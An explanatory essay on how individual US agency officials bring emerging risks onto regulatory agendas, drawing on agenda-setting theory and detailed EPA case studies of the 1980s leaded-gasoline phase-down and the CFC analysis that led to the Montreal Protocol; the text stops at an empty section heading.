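# How individual officials put emerging technology risks on regulatory agendas

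## How a new risk reaches a regulator's agenda

A regulatory agenda is the set of problems a government agency is actively working on, whether or not it has proposed a rule about them. New risks reach these agendas irregularly. Chemicals, financial contracts, websites and artificial intelligence systems all came into wide use while no law mentioned them, and in each case particular officials tried to get an agency to address the dangers with its existing powers. Some succeeded and others failed, and the outcome depended a good deal on the law they worked under and when they tried.

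An agency is a public body that a legislature creates to oversee a field. In the United States, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) regulates pollution, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) food and medicines, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) investment markets, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) unfair and deceptive business conduct. The EPA and the FDA each have a single head, appointed by the president. The SEC and the FTC are commissions, where a handful of members decide by majority vote and a chair directs the staff. Career civil servants work under the appointees and usually stay when a new president takes office.

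An agency has only the powers that statutes give it, and a court can strike down any action that goes further. Congress seldom passes a new statute when a new technology appears, so an official worried about a risk that no statute names must ask whether the agency has existing authority over it, meaning power under a statute written before anyone knew of the risk. Old wording is sometimes broad enough. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans "unfair or deceptive" business practices, in language Congress adopted in 1938, and it covers misleading websites as well as misleading newspaper advertisements. In other cases the wording is too narrow, and Matthew Wansley's *Regulation of Emerging Risks* (2016) recounts a well-known failure. In 1996 the FDA, under commissioner David Kessler, declared nicotine a "drug" under the agency's own 1938 statute and issued rules to reduce smoking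 among minors. The Supreme Court struck down the rules in 2000 because it found that Congress had ruled out FDA control of tobacco, and Congress did not give the FDA that power until 2009.

The agenda is less clear-cut than the definition suggests. Federal agencies publish a list of planned rules twice a year, but Cary Coglianese and Daniel Walters report in The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Agenda-Setting* that participants at a meeting of scholars and officials doubted there was a single agenda. One participant distinguished a little "a" agenda of routine changes from a big "A" Agenda of major policy decisions. In a later article, *Agenda-Setting in the Regulatory State*, Coglianese and Walters (2016) also separate work that the law requires from work that an agency chooses. Addressing a risk that no statute names is almost always left to the agency's choice. Congress has set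 no deadline for it, and if officials leave it alone, usually no document records that they did. Outsiders can put some pressure on an agency by filing a rulemaking petition, a formal request for a rule, which the agency must eventually answer.

### Noticed, studied, regulated

An agency can know about a risk for decades without any company having to behave differently. It notices a risk when someone there raises it in a meeting, memo or speech, which has no legal effect. It studies the risk when it spends staff time and money to find out how large the danger is and what might reduce it. Companies may have to answer questions at that stage, but they can carry on with their business. Regulation begins when companies must change their conduct or face a penalty, whether because of a rule or a case against them.

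Studies that identify a new risk often don't lead to regulation. In 2011 the EPA published a draft report on groundwater at Pavillion, Wyoming, which concluded that the data best fitted a leak from hydraulic fracturing, or fracking, the pumping of pressurised fluid into rock to release oil and gas. After intense criticism, the agency handed the investigation to the state government. Encana, the company responsible for the fracking there, paid for part of the remaining research, and the state's 2015 report found it unlikely that fracking fluids had risen to the depth of the water wells. Wansley treats the episode as a sign of how little regulators know, but it could also show what happens to a weak early finding once a large industry has reason to attack it.

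### Problems, solutions, politics

The most widely used theory of how governments come to pay attention to an issue is the political scientist John Kingdon's. He presented it in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) after about 250 interviews with people in and around the federal government. Kingdon described three largely separate streams. In the problem stream, officials come to see a condition as a problem, perhaps because a statistic changes or an accident happens. In the policy stream, specialists in agencies, universities and lobby groups work on solutions, often for years before anyone in power wants one. The politics stream includes elections, turnover among senior officials, the public mood and the balance of organised interests. A policy window is a short period when a problem, a workable solution and political willingness coincide. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis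 describe the theory as intended for conditions of ambiguity, where people can think about the same problem in more than one way.

A solution generally has to exist before a problem gets a government's attention, because attention tends to shift suddenly to another subject before officials can work out options from scratch (Cairney and Zahariadis 2016). They add that many windows of opportunity open, and most close before anyone can use them.

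A policy entrepreneur is a person who uses their time, reputation or position to get a problem or a solution taken up. According to Cairney (2017), in *Three habits of successful policy entrepreneurs*, such people frame the problem, have a solution ready, and act when policymakers have a motive to choose it. Some work in public, as lobbyists and advocates do. Others are what Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) calls "hidden" entrepreneurs, such as analysts and researchers. Many agency staff also fit this description.

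Kingdon adapted his theory from an older model of how organisations make choices, and Brookings notes that the adaptation shifted the focus from the workings of the organisation to the content of policy. Yet for an official inside an agency, those workings (who signs, who can veto, which office owns the subject) may decide the outcome. The theory is also easy to fit to events afterwards, because whenever an official succeeds, one can say that a window was open. Cairney complains that most scholars apply it superficially, without connecting its concepts to their results. The theory can be tested only if researchers look for the signs of a window separately from the outcome, and count it as a failure of the theory when all three streams were favourable and nothing happened, or when an agency acted with no crisis and no friendly leadership.

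### Framing, venue and sudden change

Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones sought to explain why most policies hardly change for long periods, and then a few change a great deal at once. Their explanation, called punctuated equilibrium after a theory in evolutionary biology, appears in *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993; second edition, 2010). They argue that policy depends on how people portray an issue and which institution has jurisdiction over it, and that these two factors affect each other. Framing is the description of a problem that decides which agency and which law it seems to belong to. A venue is the body, such as an agency, court or legislature, that decides what to do about a problem. While everybody accepts one description, one small set of institutions keeps control and little changes. American nuclear power was a favourite example of theirs. While people associated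 it with cheap energy and progress, a specialised commission and a friendly committee of Congress ran it almost undisturbed. Once critics had linked it to danger, other committees, states and courts became involved, and the old arrangement collapsed within a few years.

True, Jones and Baumgartner (2006) write in *Punctuated-Equilibrium Theory* that most policy areas are usually stable, though crises do occur. Large changes can also start in small places. In a later volume, Baumgartner and Jones trace much of the change in American tobacco policy to new legal theories that Mississippi's attorney general promoted and others copied. An advocate who fails in one venue may do well to try another.

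Electronic cigarettes show how much can depend on the way a product is described, even within one agency. In 2009 the FDA refused entry to a shipment from a company called Sottera because it considered the products unapproved combinations of a drug and a device. Under that description, companies had to prove the products safe and effective before selling them. Sottera sued, and a federal appeals court held that the drug law did not apply because the company had made no therapeutic claims in its advertising. The FDA chose not to appeal and said it would use its new powers over tobacco products instead. To regulate the same devices as tobacco products, the agency first had to make a rule declaring them to be such, and it did not propose one until 2014.

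### What an official can do without a new law

Much of the work on a new risk happens before any rule exists. Officials have fairly standard options during this period, although according to *Democratizing Rule Development*, scholars have tended to treat it as a "black box" and assume that politics and well-organised groups determine what happens. The table lists the options in American practice, in order of increasing commitment. Details differ between agencies.

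| Move | What it is | Who must approve | How a successor undoes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech | An official names the risk in public | Normally only the speaker | Says something else, or nothing |
| Workshop | A public meeting where staff question companies, researchers and advocates | The chair, agency head or an office director | Holds no more of them; the transcript remains |
| Staff report | Written findings, usually with recommendations | A senior official; at the FTC, normally a vote of the commission | Ignores or disowns it |
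| Legal opinion | The agency's lawyers state whether existing authority covers the risk | The general counsel, the agency's chief lawyer | A new general counsel signs a different opinion |
| Concept release | A published set of questions that comes before any proposed rule | The agency head or a majority of commissioners | Lets it lapse |
| Compulsory information order | Companies must answer questions; at the FTC, a "6(b) study", separate from any enforcement case | A majority of commissioners | Ends the study or leaves the results unpublished; the answers stay on file |
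| Guidance | A non-binding statement of how the agency reads the law | The agency head, the commission or sometimes a staff office | Withdraws it, with no rulemaking |
| Enforcement case | A complaint that one company has broken the existing law | The agency head or a majority of commissioners, and at many agencies the Justice Department; then a judge | Drops it if it is pending; a final order is much harder to lift |
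| Proposed rule | Draft binding requirements for a whole industry | The agency head or a majority of commissioners, usually after White House review | Withdraws it by a published notice, as long as it is not final |

The White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs reviews significant rules from agencies such as the EPA, and an executive order of February 2025 extended that review to the independent commissions. Agencies also need the office's approval to send identical questions to ten or more companies, which helps explain why the FTC often sends its compulsory orders to nine or fewer.

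Actions that commit an agency more do not always last longer. A proposed rule takes more work than anything else in the table, sometimes years of drafting, but a new agency head can quickly withdraw it. An enforcement case concerns a single company, but a final FTC order normally binds that company for twenty years, and other firms' lawyers read it to judge what the commission will tolerate.

A final rule is hard for a successor to undo. Agencies usually make one through notice-and-comment rulemaking, in which they publish a proposal, take public comments and then issue a binding rule. A successor who wants to repeal the rule must go through the same procedure and give reasons that satisfy a court. In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled against the government's car-safety agency for dropping a requirement for airbags or automatic seat belts without adequately explaining why. Congress can also cancel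 a recently finished rule by a vote of both houses, if the president agrees. Apart from that, a final rule is the strongest protection an official can give a piece of work without a new statute, though it is also the hardest to get.

### Wansley on the cost of waiting

Wansley argues that an American agency facing a new risk will often put off making a rule until it knows more. For a rule to last, the agency must respond to every significant comment, and a hostile industry can send a great many. It must also show that the expected benefits justify the costs, and defend the rule before judges, who may set it aside if they find it "arbitrary" or "capricious". Each of these steps requires facts that nobody yet has about a new hazard.

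A young industry consists of small firms with no lobbyists or trade association. As it grows, it hires people, organises and learns how Washington works, so it may be strong enough to block a rule by the time the agency can justify one. Wansley calls this interest group entrenchment, and distinguishes it from the entrenchment of social norms, in which the public has grown so used to a product that restrictions would fail even without lobbying. Information alone can also divide public opinion. In a 2009 experiment that Wansley cites, people who heard almost nothing about nanotechnology did not divide along cultural lines over its risks. After receiving two paragraphs on its risks and benefits, 86% of those with hierarchical and individualist outlooks thought the benefits were greater, compared with 23% of those with egalitarian or communitarian ones. A public workshop supplies the same sort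 of information, so an official who holds one may divide opinion too.

E-cigarettes are Wansley's clearest example. When the FDA finally proposed its rule in April 2014, it wrote, "We do not currently have sufficient data about these products". Between 2011 and 2014, the share of high-school students who had used an e-cigarette in the previous month rose from 1.5% to 13.4%. In 2012 the tobacco company Lorillard bought the e-cigarette brand blu for $135 million, and other large tobacco firms followed. For a short time before these purchases, the firms might have seen e-cigarettes as a threat and joined health campaigners in asking for strict rules, but owning e-cigarette brands gave them a strong reason not to.

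Later events only partly support the argument. The FDA issued its final rule in May 2016, when the tobacco companies were already fully invested. The next year, under new leadership, the agency issued guidance that let makers of products already on sale wait until 2022 to apply for the permission the law required. Medical groups sued, and in 2019 a federal court struck down the extension. Entrenchment therefore did not prevent the rule. It may have delayed the rule's effect, but the change of administration can explain much of that delay by itself. Wansley acknowledges that general claims of this kind cannot be proved in the abstract and have to rest on examples.

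Wansley proposes giving agencies a new power to impose a temporary moratorium. An agency would first have to show that a technology plausibly creates a significant risk. For this it would need only a theory of harm consistent with existing science, not a study demonstrating the harm. The claim that fluoride in drinking water is dangerous would fail because extensive research contradicts it. The agency would then organise randomised experiments comparing people or sites with and without the technology, and could restrict its use elsewhere while they ran. Courts would review the moratorium's timing, length and scope, but not the design of the experiments. At the end, the agency would have to make an ordinary rule or lift the restriction.

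An agency that acts early does not know whether it is doing good. A new technology may reduce one risk while creating another, in which case banning it also causes deaths. Smoking kills more than 480,000 Americans a year. When Wansley wrote, the best trial of e-cigarettes as an aid to quitting, with 657 smokers in New Zealand, had found that 7.3% of those given e-cigarettes were abstinent after six months, against 5.8% with nicotine patches and 4.1% with a placebo. These differences were too small to settle the question, though later trials have mostly favoured e-cigarettes. A strict moratorium in 2009 would have kept e-cigarettes from adult smokers as well as teenagers until the experiments ended. Wansley answers that the moratorium is temporary and that experiments would resolve the doubt sooner than the market does. This is a fair point, but it works less well for harms that take decades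 to appear. Wansley also grants that experiments may be neither feasible nor ethical for catastrophic risks, which are the risks that worry many people most about advanced AI.

A subtler objection is that established firms would use moratoria to keep out competitors. Wansley replies that these firms often prefer to buy the newcomers, as tobacco companies did with e-cigarette makers. That may not be true in every industry.

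The full proposal needs a statute, and Wansley doubts that Congress would pass one. The closest option under existing law is an interim final rule, which takes effect immediately and invites comments afterwards. Agencies issued 15% of their major rules this way between 2003 and 2010. To use one, an agency must show "good cause" for skipping the usual procedure, and courts interpret that phrase narrowly. A wave of helicopter accidents has qualified, but a court seems very unlikely to accept that an agency had to hurry because the industry was about to acquire lobbyists.

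### Weiser on entrepreneurial agencies

The law professor Philip Weiser, who had advised the Obama White House on technology and later became attorney general of Colorado, argues in *Entrepreneurial Administration* (2017) that the main obstacle is inertia. An agency head who tries something new and fails has made a visible mistake, while few people notice the mistake of doing nothing about a growing problem. Career staff can also usually outlast any appointee. In Weiser's view, the law gives agencies more room to act than they use, and they lack leaders willing to use it.

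Weiser argues instead that agencies can earn authority. An agency tries something modest within its present powers, measures the result and corrects it, and Congress then decides whether to write the experiment into law, change it, tolerate it or stop it. The EPA began Energy Star, the label for energy-efficient appliances, in the early 1990s without specific instruction from Congress, relying on a general Clean Air Act provision about "non-regulatory strategies" for reducing pollution. Congress wrote the programme into law in 2005. The programme had flaws, since manufacturers certified their own products, and when government auditors submitted twenty products that did not qualify, the EPA accepted fifteen. After that the agency required tests in accredited laboratories.

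Weiser uses the economist Alfred Kahn as an example of what one person can do. Kahn became chair of the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled American air fares and routes, in 1977, when critics had written it off as a servant of the airlines. He studied how competition had worked within California and Texas, began to allow more of it nationally, and built a coalition for reform against the wishes of the established carriers. Congress deregulated the industry the following year. Weiser offers this as evidence against the view that regulated industries always control their regulators. But Weiser also notes that the political climate had come to welcome reform. In Kingdon's terms, Kahn was a capable policy entrepreneur with an open policy window, so the case doesn't show how much he could have achieved a decade earlier.

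The FTC also pursued ambitious rules in the 1970s. A congressman called it "a rogue agency gone insane", and in 1980 Congress passed a law that made its rulemaking harder. Weiser considers the FTC's conduct in that period overreach and praises the more careful commission that came later. That may be right, but it is easier to tell enterprise from overreach after Congress has reacted. Weiser lists dangers of the enterprising approach, including lawless action, damage to programmes that work tolerably well and capture by industry, and accepts that trial and error is a poor method where a single failure could be disastrous, as in nuclear safety.

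Wansley and Weiser disagree less than they seem to, because they are mostly discussing different actions. The demand for evidence that Wansley describes applies to binding rules. A speech, a workshop or a voluntary label needs very little proof, so an enterprising official can begin with those while the industry is still young. They are also among the easiest measures for the next leadership to abandon. Weiser's answer is that Congress will ratify what works, as it did with Energy Star after more than a decade. However, both Wansley and Weiser regard new legislation as slow or unlikely. Without legislation or a binding rule to protect it, the official's work lasts only as long as later appointees want to continue it.

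## EPA analysts in the 1980s: leaded gasoline and ozone-depleting chemicals

Two EPA campaigns in the 1980s produced commitments that later appointees could not easily drop. One led to a final rule that cut the lead still allowed in a gallon of leaded gasoline by 90 percent. The other led to the Montreal Protocol of 1987, a treaty limiting chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), a family of industrial chemicals that damage the ozone layer. In both cases, agency staff had first quantified the danger. They did so under President Ronald Reagan, who had promised business less regulation.

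The EPA had different kinds of evidence for leaded gasoline and CFCs. Doctors could measure lead in children's blood, and statisticians could compare the readings with the amount of lead refiners added to gasoline. For CFCs, the agency's staff had a chemical theory, a computer model and a forecast of cancers, most of them in people not yet born.

### The attempt to relax the lead limits

Refiners began adding lead to gasoline in the 1920s because it was a cheap way to raise octane, the fuel's resistance to igniting too early in the engine. In 1925, Yandell Henderson, a Yale physiologist, warned a government conference that lead poisoning would come on so gradually that leaded fuel would be in nearly universal use before the public noticed (European Environment Agency, *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*).

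The EPA first limited lead in gasoline in 1973, as much to protect catalytic converters as to protect public health. New cars were about to carry these devices, which clean exhaust gases, and lead ruins them. The agency acted under section 211(c)(1) of the Clean Air Act, which lets the administrator control or ban a fuel additive on either of two grounds, both of which lead met: its emissions may "be reasonably anticipated to endanger the public health or welfare", or they may significantly impair a pollution-control device in general use.

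In August 1981 the White House announced a review of the limits on lead in gasoline. Vice-President George Bush said the EPA would look into "quick relief for small refiners", according to a press release quoted in Oil & Gas Journal's *Former top Bush aide calls for clean fuel reform*. Arthur Fraas, who worked in the White House budget office that reviewed the EPA's rules, traces the review to refiners' claims that the limits cost them as much as $1 billion a year (*The Role of Economic Analysis in Shaping Environmental Policy*, 1991).

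Reagan had also signed an executive order that February requiring agencies to analyse the benefits as well as the costs of any major rule and, where the law allowed, to choose the option with the greatest net benefit. Before 1981 the EPA had prepared only cost analyses for its major rules. Many people expected the order to restrain regulators, but it also let analysts who found large benefits present them in the form the White House had asked for.

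The EPA's review of its lead limits led it to tighten them, the opposite of what the review's sponsors had expected. During the review, EPA staff found that blood lead in urban populations had fallen in the late 1970s along with the use of lead in gasoline. Jerome Cole of the Lead Industries Association still told the New York Times in August 1982 that there was "no scientific reason for not relaxing regulations", according to the Cry Wolf Project. The old rule had limited the average lead content of all the gasoline a refinery made, so refiners could put more lead into each leaded gallon as sales of unleaded grew. The new rule, adopted two months after Cole's remark, allowed 1.10 grams per leaded gallon, however much unleaded the refinery made.

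In *Leading the Charge*, Loeb gives refiners a larger part in this reversal. Public opinion was firmly against relaxing the rules, and companies that had already paid for equipment to make high-octane fuel without lead did not want competitors to avoid the expense. The EPA also let refineries trade lead rights, so a small plant that needed extra lead could buy the right to use it from one that needed less. Loeb's account is compatible with Fraas's, since the blood data can explain why the agency wanted a tighter limit and the split among refiners can explain why a deregulating White House accepted one.

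### From gasoline to blood

When the EPA wrote its 1982 rule, it assumed that leaded gasoline would disappear as older cars were scrapped. But many drivers put the cheaper leaded fuel into cars designed for unleaded, a practice the agency called misfuelling. In a 1983 survey, the EPA found misfuelling in about 15.5% of the vehicles that needed unleaded. When it announced the next rule, EPA (1985) expected refiners to use 35.7 billion grams of lead in 1988 under the existing limit, 67% more than it had predicted in 1982.

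In March 1984, staff in the EPA's policy office circulated a first analysis of a much lower limit on lead in gasoline. The full version, *Costs and Benefits of Reducing Lead in Gasoline* (Schwartz, Pitcher et al., 1985), came out in February 1985 and traced the effects of lead from fuel use to medical costs. Schwartz and Pitcher wrote it with Ronnie Levin, Bart Ostro and Albert Nichols, who directed the division.

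Analysts normally estimate how much of a pollutant people take in by modelling emissions, winds, where people live and what the body absorbs, with some guesswork at every stage. Schwartz and colleagues did not need these models because lead had already been measured in people's blood. A national health survey had taken samples from a representative group of Americans in the late 1970s, and city screening programmes had tested hundreds of thousands of children. The analysts compared these blood lead levels with the amount of lead sold in gasoline over the same months.

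Blood lead closely tracked gasoline lead, falling over the years as gasoline lead fell and rising every summer, when people drove more. The relationship held after the analysts allowed for income, nutrition and other sources of lead. They concluded that gasoline had supplied about half the lead in the average American's blood during the 1970s. Other sources included paint, factories and the solder in food cans.

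Gasoline lead and blood lead could have fallen together without one causing the other, so the analysts devoted a section to whether the link was causal. They checked whether changes in gasoline lead came first, whether larger doses went with larger effects, and whether the result reappeared in separate data from Chicago, New York and Louisville. The best support came from experiments in which researchers had changed the isotopes, the slightly different forms of an element's atoms, in gasoline lead so that they could identify it in people's blood. Those experiments produced a similar estimate of gasoline's share of blood lead.

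Much of the evidence existed because the EPA's 1973 rule, and cars with catalytic converters that needed unleaded fuel, had reduced lead in gasoline during the years when the survey was collecting blood samples. Without that decline, the staff would have had far less variation to study.

### From blood to dollars

The federal Centers for Disease Control (CDC) had long advised doctors to follow up any child with more than 30 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood, and had just lowered the threshold to 25. Schwartz and colleagues then estimated that limiting gasoline to 0.10 grams of lead per gallon would bring 172,000 children below the new threshold in 1986, and 52,000 below the old one.

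The analysts then estimated the cost for each of those children. Testing and treatment averaged about $900. About a fifth of the children would need three years of part-time remedial teaching, which averaged $2,600 across the whole group. The total of $3,500 per child for 172,000 children came to about $600 million for the year.

The next set of benefits came from vehicles. Lead and the chemicals that refiners added with it corroded exhaust systems, fouled spark plugs and spoiled engine oil. Removing most of the lead would save less than a fifth of a cent per mile, or around $17 a year for a car driven 10,000 miles, but the saving would apply to a great many cars. The fuel would also contain slightly more energy. And since low-lead gasoline would cost more to make than ordinary unleaded, drivers would have less reason to put leaded gasoline in cars that required unleaded, so fewer catalytic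 converters would fail and less smog would form.

The analysts also estimated the cost of making octane in other ways. They used a Department of Energy computer model of the refining industry, which finds the cheapest way to produce a given set of fuels. They ran it once with the old lead limit and once with the new one, and took the difference as the cost of the rule. If the model overstated refiners' efficiency, it did so in both runs, so most of the error cancelled out.

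For 1986, the first full year, the results were as follows, on the assumption that the rule would end 80% of misfuelling.

| Effect of the 0.10-gram limit in 1986 | Millions of 1983 dollars |
|---|---|
| Children's medical care and remedial schooling | 600 |
| Less pollution from misfuelled vehicles | 222 |
| Vehicle maintenance | 914 |
| Fuel economy | 187 |
| Total benefits relied on | 1,924 |
| Cost of refining | 608 |
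| Net benefit | 1,316 |
| Adult blood pressure, not relied on | 5,897 |

More than half of the benefit the agency relied on was money motorists would save on repairs and fuel. The children's benefits alone were slightly smaller than the refining cost in 1986 and in every later year of the forecast, but the analysts had deliberately counted little of the health gain. They gave no value to pain, to lasting damage that treatment could not reverse, or to any gain for a child already below 25 micrograms. The rule's legal basis was health and damage to catalytic converters, so it did not depend on savings on spark plugs.

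The EPA's analysts were cautious about counting lead's effect on intelligence. In EPA Journal's *Phasing Down Lead in Gasoline* (1985), Bernard Goldstein, the agency's head of research, said he believed that lead probably lowered children's IQ even at low levels, but that the EPA had not put a dollar value on this effect because it was unproven. Later accounts have blurred this. *Getting the lead out* (Drexler, 2013) credits Schwartz and Levin with showing that a ban would save billions by averting IQ losses, but the savings the 1985 analysis counted for children were in medical care and teaching.

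The estimated blood-pressure benefit, $5.9 billion, was much larger than all the other benefits combined. It rested on two new studies, one co-written by Schwartz, that linked blood lead to blood pressure in adult men. If the link was causal, the rule would prevent more than 5,000 deaths in 1986 among white men aged 40 to 59 alone. Valued at $1 million each, those deaths accounted for most of the estimate. The agency published the estimate but said it had not relied on it, because other scientists had not had time to examine the studies. Goldstein also had doubts because workers in lead plants, who had far more lead in their blood, had not generally suffered more heart attacks and strokes. Leaving the estimate out probably made the rule easier to defend, since the benefits would still be three times the costs even if opponents discredited the most contested claim.

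The staff also considered whether the agency could avoid a new rule by catching drivers who used leaded gasoline illegally. Annual inspections of the cars not already in inspection programmes would have cost about $650 million a year, more than the rule itself. Even perfect enforcement would have cut lead emissions by no more than 30%, since most buyers of leaded gasoline were using it legally.

The analysts also tested refiners' complaints about feasibility. They ran the model again with high demand, older equipment, no imports and no fuel in storage. The lead cuts became infeasible in the model only when several of these conditions occurred together in summer. To give refiners more flexibility, the EPA planned to let them "bank" credits for cutting lead early in 1985 and use them later, which the analysts expected to save the industry about $200 million.

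One objection kept the agency from banning leaded gasoline. Some older engines relied on lead to protect their valve seats, the surfaces on which the valves close. The US Army had switched 7,600 vehicles to unleaded fuel in the 1970s and seen no unusual wear, but the agency wanted more evidence. On 4 March 1985 the administrator, Lee Thomas, announced that the lead limit would fall from 1.10 grams per leaded gallon to 0.50 on 1 July and to 0.10 on 1 January 1986.

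### Whether the lead analysis made the difference

In the EPA's own assessment, *EPA's Use of Benefit-Cost Analysis*, Clark (1987) writes that the agency was under "no legislative or other pressure" to revise the standard again after the 1982 rule, and did so in large part because the analysis showed such dramatic net benefits. Clark puts these at $6.7 billion for 1985 to 1992. Fraas gives $5.9 billion for the same years, which may reflect a different assumption about misfuelling.

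Clark concedes that the agency might have adopted the rule without the analysis. This carries weight because Clark's report came from the same policy office as the analysis, which gave Clark good reason to praise it. A former director of that office goes further in Resources, writing that the 1985 study "spurred a dramatic reduction" in gasoline lead. Nichols made a more modest claim in EPA Journal two months after the rule, writing that the first report had helped bring about a proposal less than two years after the previous rule, and that the estimated health gains had helped speed up the process and shorten the timetable.

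The rival explanations are not equally strong. No court had set a deadline, but a court ruling did help the agency. In April 1983 a federal appeals court upheld part of the 1982 rule and struck down part (*Small Refiner Lead Phase-Down Task Force v. EPA*, Environmental Law Reporter, 1983). The judges added that the evidence would have justified banning lead from gasoline, so the agency's lawyers had little reason to fear a legal challenge to a lower limit.

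New science mattered a great deal, but its influence is hard to separate from that of the staff's work. Joseph Annest and colleagues published the national survey's finding that blood lead levels were falling in the New England Journal of Medicine in June 1983. The EPA's analysts had used the same data to make their own estimates. The CDC lowered its blood lead threshold after the proposal, so the change cannot have caused it, but it strengthened the case for moving quickly and more than tripled the number of children counted as at risk.

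The change of administrator is the hardest rival explanation to dismiss. Anne Gorsuch, Reagan's first appointee, resigned in March 1983 amid a scandal over the agency's toxic-waste programme. Her successor, William Ruckelshaus, had been the EPA's first head and needed to restore its reputation. He proposed the new lead limit in the summer of 1984, and Lee Thomas, who took over early in 1985, made it final and brought the first cut forward by six months. An administrator with Gorsuch's priorities might have ignored the March 1984 report. But the 1982 tightening happened under Gorsuch, so an unsympathetic leadership had already acted on the blood data.

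Refiners' interests had also changed since 1981. Many now had the equipment to make octane without lead, and about three-quarters of refineries bought or sold lead rights in a typical quarter. The analysis probably made the cut in lead come sooner and go deeper. Lead use would have fallen anyway, though slowly, and the analysts did not expect leaded fuel to drop below 20% of gasoline sales under the existing rules. The EPA considered a ban for 1988 but never issued one. Congress enacted a ban in 1990, which took effect for road vehicles at the start of 1996.

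### A forecast for the ozone layer

CFCs came into use in the 1930s as a safe refrigerant. They do not burn, are barely toxic and react with almost nothing, so manufacturers also put them into spray cans, foam and cleaning fluids for electronics. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out what happens to them in the atmosphere, which Rowland later explained for general readers in *Our Fragile Atmosphere*, the December 1986 issue of EPA Journal. Because nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks CFCs down, they drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light splits them and frees their chlorine. One chlorine atom can destroy about 100,000 molecules of ozone, which screens out most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet radiation. The common CFCs last for roughly 75 to 110 years, so they would go on destroying ozone long after emissions stopped.

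Unlike most of the risks in these cases, ozone depletion was already covered by a law. A 1977 amendment to the Clean Air Act told the EPA to regulate any substance that "may reasonably be anticipated" to affect the stratosphere in a way that endangers public health or welfare. Congress left the administrator to judge whether CFCs met that test. The government banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, and in 1980 the EPA published a notice that it was considering limits on the remaining uses. After Reagan took office, the agency let the matter rest. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, sued in 1984, arguing that the 1980 notice had already triggered a duty to regulate. The resulting court schedule required the EPA to propose a rule, or decide against one, by May 1987 and to take final action by November.

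John Hoffman and Stephen Seidel did much of the EPA's work that followed. Hoffman led the agency's ozone team and its risk assessment, and Seidel, a policy analyst, worked on the options for regulation and on the international talks. In January 1986 the agency published a plan to hold a series of public workshops before the court deadline, some with the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP). At the workshops, scientists, manufacturers and foreign officials argued over how fast CFC use would grow and what controls would cost, before any government had to take a position. That summer the EPA and UNEP also held a large scientific conference on the effects of ozone loss.

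The risk assessment had four steps. The staff projected future CFC production, estimated how much ozone the emissions would destroy, calculated how much more ultraviolet radiation would reach the ground, and estimated how much disease that would cause. The last two steps were based on measurements. Skin cancer is more common among white Americans who live closer to the equator, so researchers could estimate the effect of a given increase in ultraviolet light. *Stratospheric Ozone* (Nangle, 1989) gives a common rule of thumb that a 1% fall in ozone lets in 2% more damaging radiation and causes 4% more skin cancer. Other estimates went as high as 8%.

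The first step was much less certain. Nangle reports projections of average growth in the two main CFCs ranging from 0.2% to 4.7% a year over 65 years. Production would rise by about 14% over that period at the lower rate and roughly twentyfold at the higher one.

The estimates were alarming but differed widely. In the December 1986 issue, Medwin Mintzis, a dermatologist, cited a new EPA study that forecast 40 million cases of skin cancer and up to 800,000 deaths over 88 years if current trends continued. These must have been additional cases, because Americans were already developing half a million a year, which would come to 44 million over that period even without ozone loss. Nangle, citing the EPA's 1987 assessment, gives 153.6 million additional cases of the less dangerous kinds of skin cancer by 2075 if CFCs were not controlled. The larger number may include cases that occur after 2075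 in people born before then. Both estimates covered only the United States.

In 1987, the EPA estimated that a freeze on halons, a related group of chemicals used in fire extinguishers, and a 50% cut in CFCs would reduce the number of extra skin cancer cases from 153.6 million to 3.7 million, or by about 98%. This comparison was more useful for policy than either total, because strict controls would look worthwhile even if the true totals were far from these estimates.

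Thomas wrote in EPA Journal about ozone loss and global warming that "we do not believe that harm can yet be attributed directly to them". But he argued that waiting until the damage was plain might leave too little time to prevent it, so the agency would have to act under uncertainty. He also wanted rules strict enough to push companies into developing substitutes, and argued that American rules alone could not solve a global problem.

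### The road to Montreal

Industry's position was shifting. Richard Barnett, chairman of the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, which represented makers and users of the chemicals, wrote in the same issue that there was "ample time" to find solutions. He warned that hasty rules could push companies towards more toxic chemicals or waste energy. The concern about toxicity had some merit, as CFCs had replaced ammonia in refrigerators because they were safer. The Alliance most feared a rule that applied only in the United States and handed the market to foreign competitors. In September 1986 it had endorsed a worldwide limit on growth, and DuPont, the largest producer, said it could have substitutes ready in about five years if regulation created a market for them. Rowland pointed out that companies already held patents on one chlorine-free replacement, though nobody made it on a large scale.

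Diplomats negotiated the treaty. Governments had signed a convention in Vienna in March 1985 that committed them to research and cooperation but not to cuts. Mostafa Tolba, the Egyptian scientist who ran UNEP, kept pressing for binding limits, and talks on a protocol began in Geneva in December 1986. Richard Benedick of the State Department led the American delegation, which asked for a freeze followed by cuts of up to 95%. The European Community preferred a cap on production capacity, which would have cost its manufacturers little for years.

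In the spring of 1987 officials in several departments in Washington tried to weaken the American position, and newspapers reported that the interior secretary, Donald Hodel, had suggested that people could rely on hats, sunglasses and sunscreen. Thomas and the State Department defended the position. The president's Council of Economic Advisers then did its own analysis and found that preventing the skin cancer deaths was worth far more than the controls would cost. Reagan approved a strong position in June. On 16 September, 24 countries and the European Community signed a protocol to cut CFC production and consumption to half their 1986 levels by the end of the 1990s and to freeze halons.

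The staff's contribution is hard to isolate because so many people pushed in the same direction. There is a strong case that the lawsuit set the timing. Without it, the EPA would have had no deadline for a decision, and American manufacturers would have had less reason to fear a domestic rule and prefer a treaty. The ozone hole added urgency. British scientists reported in May 1985 that spring ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by 40% since the 1960s, which no model had predicted. But an American expedition in 1986 would not yet blame CFCs for the hole, and Benedick later wrote that the negotiators set it aside because nobody could explain it.

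A change of administrator mattered here too, because Thomas took the forecast seriously and used it to argue against cabinet members. The assessment was most important in that argument. The White House required estimates of benefits and costs, and the assessment gave opponents there an estimate of both that they had to answer. It probably also helped determine the size of the cut. Without a lawsuit or a receptive administrator, the assessment might easily have stalled, as the 1980 notice did.

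### Measured and forecast harm

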